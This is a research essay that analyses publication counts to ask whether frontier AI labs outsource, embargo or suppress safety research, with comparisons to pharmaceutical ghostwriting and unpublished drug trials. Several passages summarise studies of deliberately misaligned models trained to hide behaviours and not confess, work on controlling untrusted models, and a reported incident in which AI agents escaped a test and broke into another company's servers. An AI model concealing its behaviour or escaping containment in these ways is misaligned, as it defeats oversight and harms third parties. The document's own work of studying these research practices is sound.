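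Accenture, a large consulting firm, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. A lab's own safety staff would normally do much of this. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, though this isn't a research fee. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

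Anthropic says an independent evaluator should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is big enough that it need not depend on one client's fees, but a small nonprofit in the same position might struggle to refuse that client's requests. If Anthropic's own safety teams shrank as Accenture's work grew, that would be strong evidence of outsourcing. Anthropic didn't mention such a cut in its announcement, and an author list wouldn't reveal one.

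### Ghostwriting in drug research

Drug companies have made in-house research look like the work of outsiders. *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross, Hill and colleagues, 2008) examined internal documents disclosed in lawsuits over Merck's painkiller Vioxx. According to the documents, Merck employees prepared reports of clinical trials, alone or with medical publishing companies, and then recruited academics as authors, often listing them first or second. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the manuscripts and paid publishing companies to write them, and the academic who signed was often the only named author.

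The practice went well beyond one drug. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007), in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, compared the protocols of 44 trials with the published papers. They found that in 33 of the trials, the author list left out someone who had written the protocol, done the statistical analysis or written the manuscript. Most of the missing people were statisticians.

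Ghostwriting makes outsourcing look more common than it is, because the company does not appear to have led research it directed. It could explain some of the decline in lead authorship at the drug companies, but only if ghostwriting had become more common.

There is no comparable evidence that frontier labs write safety papers and recruit outsiders to sign them. They also have less reason to, at least for ordinary research, because a well-known lab's name probably attracts readers to an AI paper. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

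Evaluations are different because their credibility depends on an outsider's name. A lab can influence an evaluator's report without writing it, by choosing what the evaluator sees and removing evidence before publication. Unlike in ghostwriting, the listed outsiders did the work, but the author list doesn't show the lab's money, models or restrictions.

Disclosure can correct this, though medicine's experience suggests it is unreliable when authors have a choice. Ross and colleagues found that 22 of 24 articles on Vioxx trials disclosed Merck's funding. Of 72 review articles, only 36 disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had received money from the company. AI evaluators are starting to publish their terms in some detail. METR lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But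 each evaluator has to negotiate with the lab it is evaluating for the right to disclose these things, and the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 show that the terms of the agreement were confidential.

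## Shifts between kinds of safety research

When a lab's papers move from one subject to another, the research on the old subject may have moved elsewhere, as drug discovery supposedly did when the large firms' papers shifted from chemistry towards the clinic. If a lab publishes six papers a year on defending models against hostile inputs and then publishes none, it may have dropped the subject, handed it to outsiders or carried on without publishing. Outsiders' publications can help narrow this down, because if outsiders have taken over the work, their papers on it should become more common as the lab's disappear.

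Research on a subject can also move between labs when a researcher changes jobs. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2. After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, the team's co-leader Jan Leike said he would continue AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. A move like that can lower one lab's output on a subject and raise another's without any outsourcing.

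### The labs' subjects from 2022 to 2024

Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, 39% were on training models with human feedback and 24% were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Another 13% were on robustness and 11% on safety evaluations. None of the other seven subjects had more than three papers.

Whether that mix was unusual depends on what everyone else was publishing. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed 2,182 of them as safety research. The table pairs the categories that correspond most closely, combining some of Silva's. The match is rough, and the periods covered differ.

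| Subject | Three labs, 2022 to July 2024 | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback (alignment training and scalable oversight at the conferences) | 31 (39%) | 511 (23%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 761 (35%) |
| Robustness (including red-teaming, or deliberate attacks on models) | 10 (13%) | 549 (25%) |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | 102 (5%) |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
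| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 (0.9%) |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 2 (0.1%) |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately build with a dangerous trait, such as deception, so that they can study it. Control means limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries to cause harm. The labs and everyone else at these conferences published almost nothing on either subject, so the gaps are poor evidence that the labs had handed the work to outsiders. However, Silva left out workshops, preprints and the conferences' tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new subjects often appear first.

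The baseline also changes over time. Interpretability fell from 55.9% of the conference safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while the number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to more than 400. A lab whose interpretability share fell by a similar amount might only be following the field.

A lab may be working in a category even if a search finds no papers there. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. Their search missed work at DeepMind, which had a team on game theory and multi-agent research and had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for traits such as cooperation.

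### Measuring the spread of subjects

If a lab outsourced its less central subjects, its own papers would become concentrated on fewer of them. Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat, puts that concentration into one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of papers on subject $i$. If every paper is on the same subject, $H$ is 0. If the papers are spread evenly over eleven subjects, it is $\ln 11$, or about 2.40. Delaney and colleagues' nine non-empty categories had 31, 19, 10, 9, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 papers, so

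$$H = -\left(\tfrac{31}{80}\ln\tfrac{31}{80} + \tfrac{19}{80}\ln\tfrac{19}{80} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{80}\ln\tfrac{1}{80}\right) \approx 1.70$$

The two empty categories add nothing. Since $e^{1.70}$ is about 5.5, the papers were about as varied as if the labs had divided them equally among five or six subjects.

With 80 papers, chance alone could easily move $H$ by 0.1 in either direction. Even if every paper were independent, two lists of this size would have to differ by about 0.27 before we could be reasonably confident of a real change. If the labs had published six papers on model organisms instead of one, $H$ would have risen only to 1.79, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

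Small samples also tend to miss rare subjects, which makes $H$ too low. Splitting the list into two halves of 40 papers would give each half an $H$ about 0.05 lower, on average, than that of the whole list. A lab that published fewer papers could therefore seem to be narrowing its research even if its mix of subjects hadn't changed.

The result also depends on the categories. Silva's safety papers give an $H$ of about 1.93, which seems more diverse than the labs' 1.70, but Silva used 19 categories, so the maximum is higher. Silva's papers reach 66% of their maximum, and the labs' papers reach 71%. $H$ also doesn't depend on which subjects the papers cover. If the labs had replaced all 19 interpretability papers with 19 on control, $H$ would still be 1.70. Following individual subjects is therefore more useful for finding evidence of outsourcing.

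### New work on model organisms

Labs have published considerably more on model organisms since 2024. In early 2025, researchers outside OpenAI found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a misaligned "persona". They list no affiliation except OpenAI, which also published an explanation for a wider audience, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

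In this case the subject moved from outside researchers into the lab, the opposite of outsourcing. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up on OpenAI's separate alignment website, reports that the misaligned models also had less activity in some other internal features, and that restoring that activity could make them behave well again. Someone sorting these papers might reasonably put them under interpretability, because they are about a model's internal workings. A count by subject would then miss most of OpenAI's new work on model organisms.

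Anthropic's work involved more outsiders. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test methods of finding hidden behaviour, with four models for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Each was then trained further, in one of two ways, not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. With a tool that generated many varied prompts for the models to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%.

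Five of the eleven authors were on Anthropic's staff, and another five, including the first author, were in its fellowship programme. The remaining author was from the mentoring scheme MATS and the University of Freiburg. The paper therefore adds to Anthropic's output on a subject that once had almost no papers. Anthropic had already published on model organisms, and its staff still made up nearly half of the authors, so there is little reason to think it was abandoning the subject.

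Google DeepMind seems to have taken up control, another subject on which Delaney and colleagues found no papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, lists a Loss of Control team there, whose work includes control and tests of alignment. A list of teams shows that a company has assigned people to a subject, even if they haven't published anything. It doesn't show how many people, or whether they used to do the same work under another name.

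### Ethics and products in use

According to Strauss and colleagues, companies concentrate on alignment and testing research, which mostly concerns models before release. Their claim that only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias is too strong, since Google's own selection of its recent publications included a toolkit for finding health-related biases in language models. Silva found that ethics stayed at between 5% and 7% of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, so a general loss of interest would not fully explain a decline at the companies.

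Part of the decline may reflect a change in how companies describe bias. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly treat it as part of a model's personality, to be corrected before release, rather than as a statistical pattern in how a product treats different groups. A paper on giving a model balanced political views might once have counted as bias research and now count as alignment research.

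They also searched for papers on high-risk uses and effects of AI, from medicine and finance to misinformation and copyright. These made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The table gives the number of papers in each area, by fractional counting, and the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers.

| Area | Companies | Universities | Companies, per 1,000 | Universities, per 1,000 |
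| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Effects on users' behaviour | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The companies' neglect is clearest in medicine and misinformation. They published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, which makes commercial sense because customers want a model that makes fewer mistakes. AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, which gave them an obvious reason to keep quiet on the subject, but the universities published just as little on it. The search was also crude. It identified medical papers by words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would probably have missed a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients.

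None of this suggests that companies paid universities to take over research on medicine or misinformation. Academics can choose these subjects for themselves, and the companies may have had less interest in them.

OpenAI's choice of words doesn't confirm a retreat from ethics, because "ethics" and related words were never prominent in its writing. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied the company's website articles and publications from December 2015 to July 2025. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times and "risk" 386 times, but "ethics" and related words only 7 times, which was the highest yearly figure for ethics in the period. The totals also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI wrote each year.

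The word appeared in 17.2% of OpenAI's research papers and 3.8% of its web articles. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that working with outsiders gives the company more reason to discuss ethics. If so, a lab that wrote fewer papers with academics might seem to be abandoning ethics even if its own researchers' interests hadn't changed.

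Word counts can also mislead when a word has two meanings. The word "policy" appeared 143 times in OpenAI's 2017 articles, before the company wrote much about regulation. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, a policy is the rule the model uses to choose its actions. By 2023, the word more often referred to rules for people and companies.

### Some subjects are easier to publish

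The main weakness of using paper counts to measure how much work labs do on each subject is that some subjects are much safer to publish, or more useful to the lab, than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish. It helps a lab recruit researchers, and explaining how a model represents an idea rarely shows anyone how to misuse the model. Some robustness research is riskier to publish because a detailed account of a defence can help attackers get around it. Delaney and colleagues conclude that labs may neglect robustness even less than the number of papers suggests.

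If labs published 80% of their interpretability results but only 40% of their robustness results, the 19 and 10 papers in Delaney and colleagues' list would represent about 24 and 25 finished results. The two subjects would be about equal in size, even though one had almost twice as many papers. If the labs then became more cautious and published only 20% of their robustness results, that subject would fall to 5 papers without anyone leaving it. (The percentages are invented, as nobody outside the labs knows the real ones.)

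A company may choose not to publish a safety evaluation because a bad result can harm its reputation, and because a published test becomes less useful if its questions end up in the next model's training data. Research on honesty could make models more reliable and so more valuable, which gives a lab a commercial reason to keep it from competitors. Labs have some reason to withhold even interpretability research, since a better understanding of how models work could help a rival build a stronger model.

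How easy a study is to publish also depends on its methods. The 56 models in AuditBench were versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, which anyone can download, so Sheshadri and colleagues could release them all without giving away Anthropic's own model. Anthropic might not have published the same experiment on an unreleased Claude model.

### Using incentives to correct the count

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also assessed how much reason a company had to work on each subject, based on its reputation, current and likely regulation, and whether the research would make its products more useful. Companies had strong reasons of all three kinds to work on human feedback, especially its usefulness. They had weak reasons to work on model organisms, because news that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model might alarm the public, encourage regulation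 and, if the company's products later caused harm, help to show that it had known of the danger.

Delaney and colleagues then compared these incentives with the number of papers on each subject. When a subject has few papers, companies may still be studying it privately if they have good reason to, but it is more likely to be neglected if their incentives are weak. The researchers listed model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (building AI in ways that are safer from the start) as subjects with few papers and weak incentives, and suggested that these might progress slowly without outside funding or effort. They expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model).

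Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team fits Delaney and colleagues' prediction about control. The researchers expected model organisms to remain unattractive to companies in general, but allowed that Anthropic might continue with the subject because it had pioneered the work. They didn't anticipate OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment. Before OpenAI did that research, outsiders had shown that the problem could arise in one of its models, which gave the company a more immediate reason to study it. Model organisms also became more useful once labs started checking new models for hidden behaviour, because labs can test their methods on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know.

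Delaney and colleagues left out the values of a company's staff and leaders because it was unclear how these would affect the choice of research topics. Leaving them out is reasonable for a general forecast, but it matters when only three companies are involved. By one of their counts, Anthropic produced 12 of 17 interpretability papers, and they suggest this may reflect its history and values more than any incentive the labs share.

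A more basic problem is that an incentive to do research can also be an incentive not to publish it. A company that finds honesty research useful, for example, also has a reason to keep the results private. Delaney and colleagues recognise this, but they mostly analyse why companies would do the research and don't estimate how much companies withhold. If companies have strong incentives to study a subject but publish few papers on it, they could be doing a lot of research in secret or none at all.

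The analysis is most useful for its main purpose, finding subjects that companies probably neglect. To correct the paper counts, someone would have to rate each subject on both the reasons to do the research and the reasons to publish it. Robustness would rate high for research and low for publication, so a fall in robustness papers would be weak evidence that a lab had stopped the work or given it to someone else. A fall in interpretability papers would be stronger evidence, because labs have less reason to withhold them.

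## What the companies hold back

Frontier labs review safety papers before deciding whether to publish them, and most of what outsiders know about that review comes from journalists and former employees. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't seem to have published the rules their reviewers follow. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies have published safety policies, but those cover how to handle dangerous models, not the release of research.

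A few general statements come closest to a written policy. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Anthropic explained in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) that it generally doesn't publish work on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. If both companies follow these statements, safety research would be the last thing they hold back. But neither statement covers safety papers that would help a competitor or embarrass the company.

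### What a reviewer can do to a paper

Each decision a company's reviewers can make affects the public record differently.

| Decision | Effect on the company's paper count | Effect on what readers learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | None | None |
| Delay | Too low at first, then normal | They learn the same things later |
| Rewrite | None | They learn less, or something different |
| Publish without the company's name | One paper too few | They learn the findings but not where they came from |
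| Refuse | One paper too few | They learn nothing, unless someone else publishes the result |

The best-documented examples of rewriting come from Google in 2020, before it merged its two AI groups. In December of that year, Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported, based on internal messages and interviews with researchers, that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual check for trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis, the categorisation of people by race or gender, or bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

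One paper was about recommendation systems, the kind of AI that chooses what YouTube shows its users. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. A draft had warned that such systems can promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said instead that they can promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors had removed every reference to Google's products. It also did not credit Google researchers, for reasons Dave and Dastin couldn't determine. A search for alignment papers would probably find it, because its title ended with "Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values", but a search for Google's papers would not.

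Another of the papers, closer to what labs now call safety research, showed that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law, and Google published the rest. The published version kept the technical finding and would still be included in any count of papers.

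Google declined to comment for the Reuters story. That month, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year and that the company was working to improve its review. He was responding to a dispute over Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of AI that mimics speech. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dave and Dastin couldn't establish whether her paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

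### The embargo at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The new rules included a six-month embargo on papers considered "strategic". Researchers also needed several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com.

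Some papers never appeared. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind held back papers with sensitive information about its Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

Most of this concerns commercially valuable research in general, but DeepMind reportedly also blocked some safety papers on vulnerabilities in other AI systems, to avoid appearing hostile. Those papers are robustness research, the area where Delaney and colleagues already suspected that paper counts were too low.

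An embargo can look like a decline in research. Suppose a lab finishes 10 papers a month, and from January it holds 40% of them for six months. From January to June it publishes 6 papers a month, or 36 in total. From July to December it publishes 6 new papers a month plus 4 it had held back, or 60 in total. It publishes 96 papers that year, compared with 120 the year before. The following year it publishes 120 again.

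The number of papers missing from the first year is the monthly output, multiplied by the share held and the length of the embargo in months:

$$10 \times 0.4 \times 6 = 24$$

The lab has done the same research throughout, but a reader of the record would see a 20% fall and then 25% growth. The table compares this embargo with two other policies, all starting in January of the first year.

| Policy | Year before | First year | Second year | Third year |
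| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold 40% for six months | 120 | 96 | 120 | 120 |
| The same, but end the embargo after two years | 120 | 96 | 120 | 144 |
| Refuse 40% permanently | 120 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

An embargo therefore can't explain a decline that lasts for years unless the lab keeps lengthening it or applying it to more papers. If the lab in the example doubled the delay to twelve months at the start of the second year, it would publish 96 papers that year too.

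If the lab exempted its safety papers from the embargo, safety's share of its publications would also rise in the first year, then return to normal in the second.

Some of the fall that Strauss and colleagues found at Google DeepMind in 2024 could be a temporary gap of this kind. ITdaily traces the change of course to the 2023 merger with Google Brain, which roughly fits the timing, but accounts of the Financial Times report don't give a start date for the embargo itself. Strauss and colleagues' data end in March 2025, so they couldn't show a later recovery.

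A real embargo is probably not as harmless as the one in the example. Six months is a long time in AI, and if another group publishes the same result first, the researchers may give up on their paper. They may also leave, in which case the policy reduces the research done as well as the research published. One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and some left DeepMind as a direct result.

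Like Google, Meta tightened its publication rules in 2025. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that Meta had added another review before its FAIR laboratory could publish. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cites six people familiar with the matter, some of whom thought the change limited their scientific freedom. heise online's *FAIR* quotes Meta's reply that it had "not prevented researchers from publishing". FAIR does mostly general AI research, which is related to safety research but distinct from it, and an additional review doesn't necessarily mean that fewer papers come out.

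### When reviewers refuse the bad news

Two labs can refuse to publish the same number of papers and leave very different records. Suppose each finishes 120 studies a year, half of them with results the company would rather not publicise, and each refuses to publish 48. If the first lab's refusals are unrelated to the results, it publishes 36 welcome findings and 36 unwelcome ones. If the second refuses only unwelcome findings, it publishes 60 welcome ones and 12 unwelcome ones, so 83% of its papers report welcome findings. Counting papers would not distinguish the two labs, because both publish 72.

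Former OpenAI staff have accused the company of this kind of selection, though mainly in economics research. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing findings on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and that at least two people had left the economic research team as a result. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

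OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading developer of AI it was expected to take responsibility for the outcomes. That could mean publishing bad news with a plan attached, or waiting until there is a plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose background is in political damage control.

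Saunders discusses more examples from a 2026 New York Times report in *AI Politics 13*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Lehane had dropped or sidelined studies of AI's environmental impact, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between cities and the countryside, how ChatGPT influences users' career decisions, and the long-run economy. Lehane said on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics".

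Only the study of career decisions comes close to safety research, under a definition as broad as that of Strauss and colleagues, who included effects on users' behaviour. It is also unclear how far most of the studies had progressed. A company does less research if it drops a study at the planning stage, but publishes less of the research it does if it drops the study once the results are in. Saunders thinks OpenAI had produced the long-run forecasts and kept them private, but says it started the study of men's and women's use and then abandoned it.

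He contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which has published research showing that junior engineers who used its coding tool were not much faster and understood their work less well. He also points out that publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand. A finding that is unwelcome at one company may therefore be useful publicity for another, so labs may hold back different kinds of results.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy and led its AGI Readiness team, made a complaint closer to safety. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that it was hard for him to publish on all the topics he cared about. He didn't accuse OpenAI of suppressing a particular result. Fortune's (2024) report on his departure also describes an earlier case, in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, criticised the board member Helen Toner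 for co-authoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. The paper was already public, and Toner wasn't on OpenAI's research staff, so this was pressure on an author rather than publication review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. As far as anyone has said, their dismissal didn't involve a blocked paper either. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a company spokesperson says an investigation confirmed that they had broken OpenAI's policies on sensitive information.

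In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident. OpenAI had also asked METR for an independent investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what each of them said about the reasons.

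Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was part of his job. Wang said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

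OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

The dismissals may affect what OpenAI publishes, whichever account is right. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the abrupt way OpenAI carried out and communicated the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak up. A researcher who is unsure what counts as sensitive may not write up an awkward finding or may not mention it to an outside evaluator. There would be no record of a refusal, because nobody submitted anything. How often this happens is unknown. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR.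 That hasn't happened. OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November, though with limits on what METR can see and publish.

### A safety team moves to the lobbying division

In 2026 Google decided to move a team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, so its work is safety research under most definitions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, says some members feared for the independence of their research and for their access to Gemini's developers. Some asked to join research teams staying at DeepMind, but Google refused.

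Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes, saying that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Two years earlier it had given a similar reason for a move in the opposite direction, when *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams from its research division would join DeepMind to be nearer to where the company builds its models. It isn't clear whether the two moves involved any of the same people.

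The team's fears about the future are reasonable, because a department that lobbies governments has an obvious interest in what its researchers say about risk, but nobody has reported that the new division has blocked a paper. The transfer could change the publication record even if the team publishes as freely as before. If its members start giving "Google" as their affiliation instead of "Google DeepMind", the lab's recorded safety output will fall while Google's total stays the same.

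### Good reasons and bad ones

Misuse risk, user security and commercial value are all good reasons to withhold research, but they usually justify delaying a paper or leaving out some details rather than permanently withholding all of it. A paper on a flaw in a model stops being dangerous when the developer fixes the flaw, and a better training method loses its commercial value as competitors work it out. If a study of biological weapons contains dangerous instructions, a lab can often publish the finding without them, though occasionally the finding itself is dangerous. Embarrassment lasts longer as a motive, because a result that makes a product look bad will do so for as long as the company sells it.

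The motives are hard to separate in a particular case. If DeepMind had delayed a paper on another company's model until that company fixed the flaw, few researchers would have objected. The reported reason, a wish not to seem hostile, is harder to defend, but a reviewer could have had both reasons in mind. The lawyers who cut the legal discussion from Google's paper on training data could fairly have said that computer scientists aren't experts on copyright, but they were also protecting a company that might be sued over copyright.

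Withheld research may still reach other labs. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why labs might hoard such work, suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help them share sensitive results privately. The Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement between labs, but the agreement's full text isn't public. If labs exchange unpublished safety results, the public record understates both what the industry knows and what each lab has done.

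### How drug trials count what is missing

In medicine, researchers can measure how many clinical trials go unpublished because they have lists of the trials that companies ran. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 American law requires sponsors to register most trials of approved drugs and devices and to post the results in a public database, normally within a year of completion. Compliance is still only partial, as Saunders notes, but researchers can see which registered trials have no results.

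Turner and colleagues used such a list in "Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy" (2008), which compared the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) files on 74 trials of twelve antidepressants with the medical literature. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must tell the FDA, before they know the results, about the trials they intend to rely on.

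| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The drug companies published 69% of the trials, and nearly all of the 31% they left unpublished had disappointing results. The publication rate alone would not have shown this bias, which was the worst of the problem. In the journals, 94% of the published trials seemed positive, whereas the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Eleven of the disappointing trials were published in a way that made them look successful, much as warnings were removed from Google's paper on recommendation systems.

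Registration didn't stop clinical trials from going unpublished. Jones and colleagues examined 585 large registered trials in "Non-publication of large randomized clinical trials" (2013) and found that 29% were unpublished, typically five years after they ended. The rate was 32% for trials with industry funding and 18% for trials without it.

We can't assume that AI labs withhold about 30% of their safety research too. Clinical trials are expensive and involve patients, which creates pressure to publish, and sponsors have to write down their plans before they start. Much AI research begins as a quick experiment that nobody would think to register. A register would suit safety tests on new models better, since these have a clear subject and a date. SemiAnalysis could work out how few Chinese models had safety results published because model releases are public, but only a register of tests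 would show how many of the other models the companies had tested.

### What disclosure laws require

No AI disclosure law seems to require a list of completed safety studies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as they safely can.

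The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for more detail on the most capable models. Much of that detail goes to the EU's AI Office rather than the public.

Both sets of rules focus on models and their risks. A lab could comply fully and still shelve a study of why a training method makes models deceptive, as long as it reported the risks of the models it released. The rules could reveal some findings that would otherwise stay private, but they don't provide the total number of finished studies, and nobody can calculate how many are missing without it.

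### A separate measure of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't depend on papers, so it offers a partial check on whether the companies are becoming more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100. The average score rose from 37 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Much of that movement comes from changes in the index. In 2024 the companies could include previously unpublished information in the reports they submitted, which accounts for much of the rise. In 2025 Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added some low-scoring companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Individual companies' scores are more useful than the average. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

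The drops in Google's and Anthropic's scores are small enough that new indicators could explain them. Anthropic also didn't submit a report for 2025, so Wan and colleagues gathered its information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. OpenAI's drop is harder to dismiss, because it went from second in 2023 to second to last in 2025 among the six companies that Wan and colleagues have scored every year.

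Wan and colleagues found that companies often disclose the results of safety tests but usually give too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. This supports the suspicion that system cards are a poor substitute for papers. But the index measures what a company says about its main model, so a lab could score well or badly regardless of how much of its safety research it publishes.

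## Telling outsourcing from secrecy and other causes

Suppose a lab publishes 40 in-house safety papers and 20 joint papers with outsiders in one year, then 24 of each three years later. Its in-house papers have fallen by 40%, and joint papers have risen from 33% to 50% of the total. If each published result makes one paper, this could be because the lab outsourced research and did less in-house, or because it did more in-house but published a smaller share of the results.

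| | Earlier | Later | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house papers | 40 | 24 | −40% |
| In-house results, if the lab publishes 50% throughout | 80 | 48 | −40% |
| In-house results, if the published share falls from 50% to 20% | 80 | 120 | +50% |

The general relation is

$$\frac{\text{later results}}{\text{earlier results}} = \frac{\text{later papers}}{\text{earlier papers}} \times \frac{\text{earlier published share}}{\text{later published share}}$$

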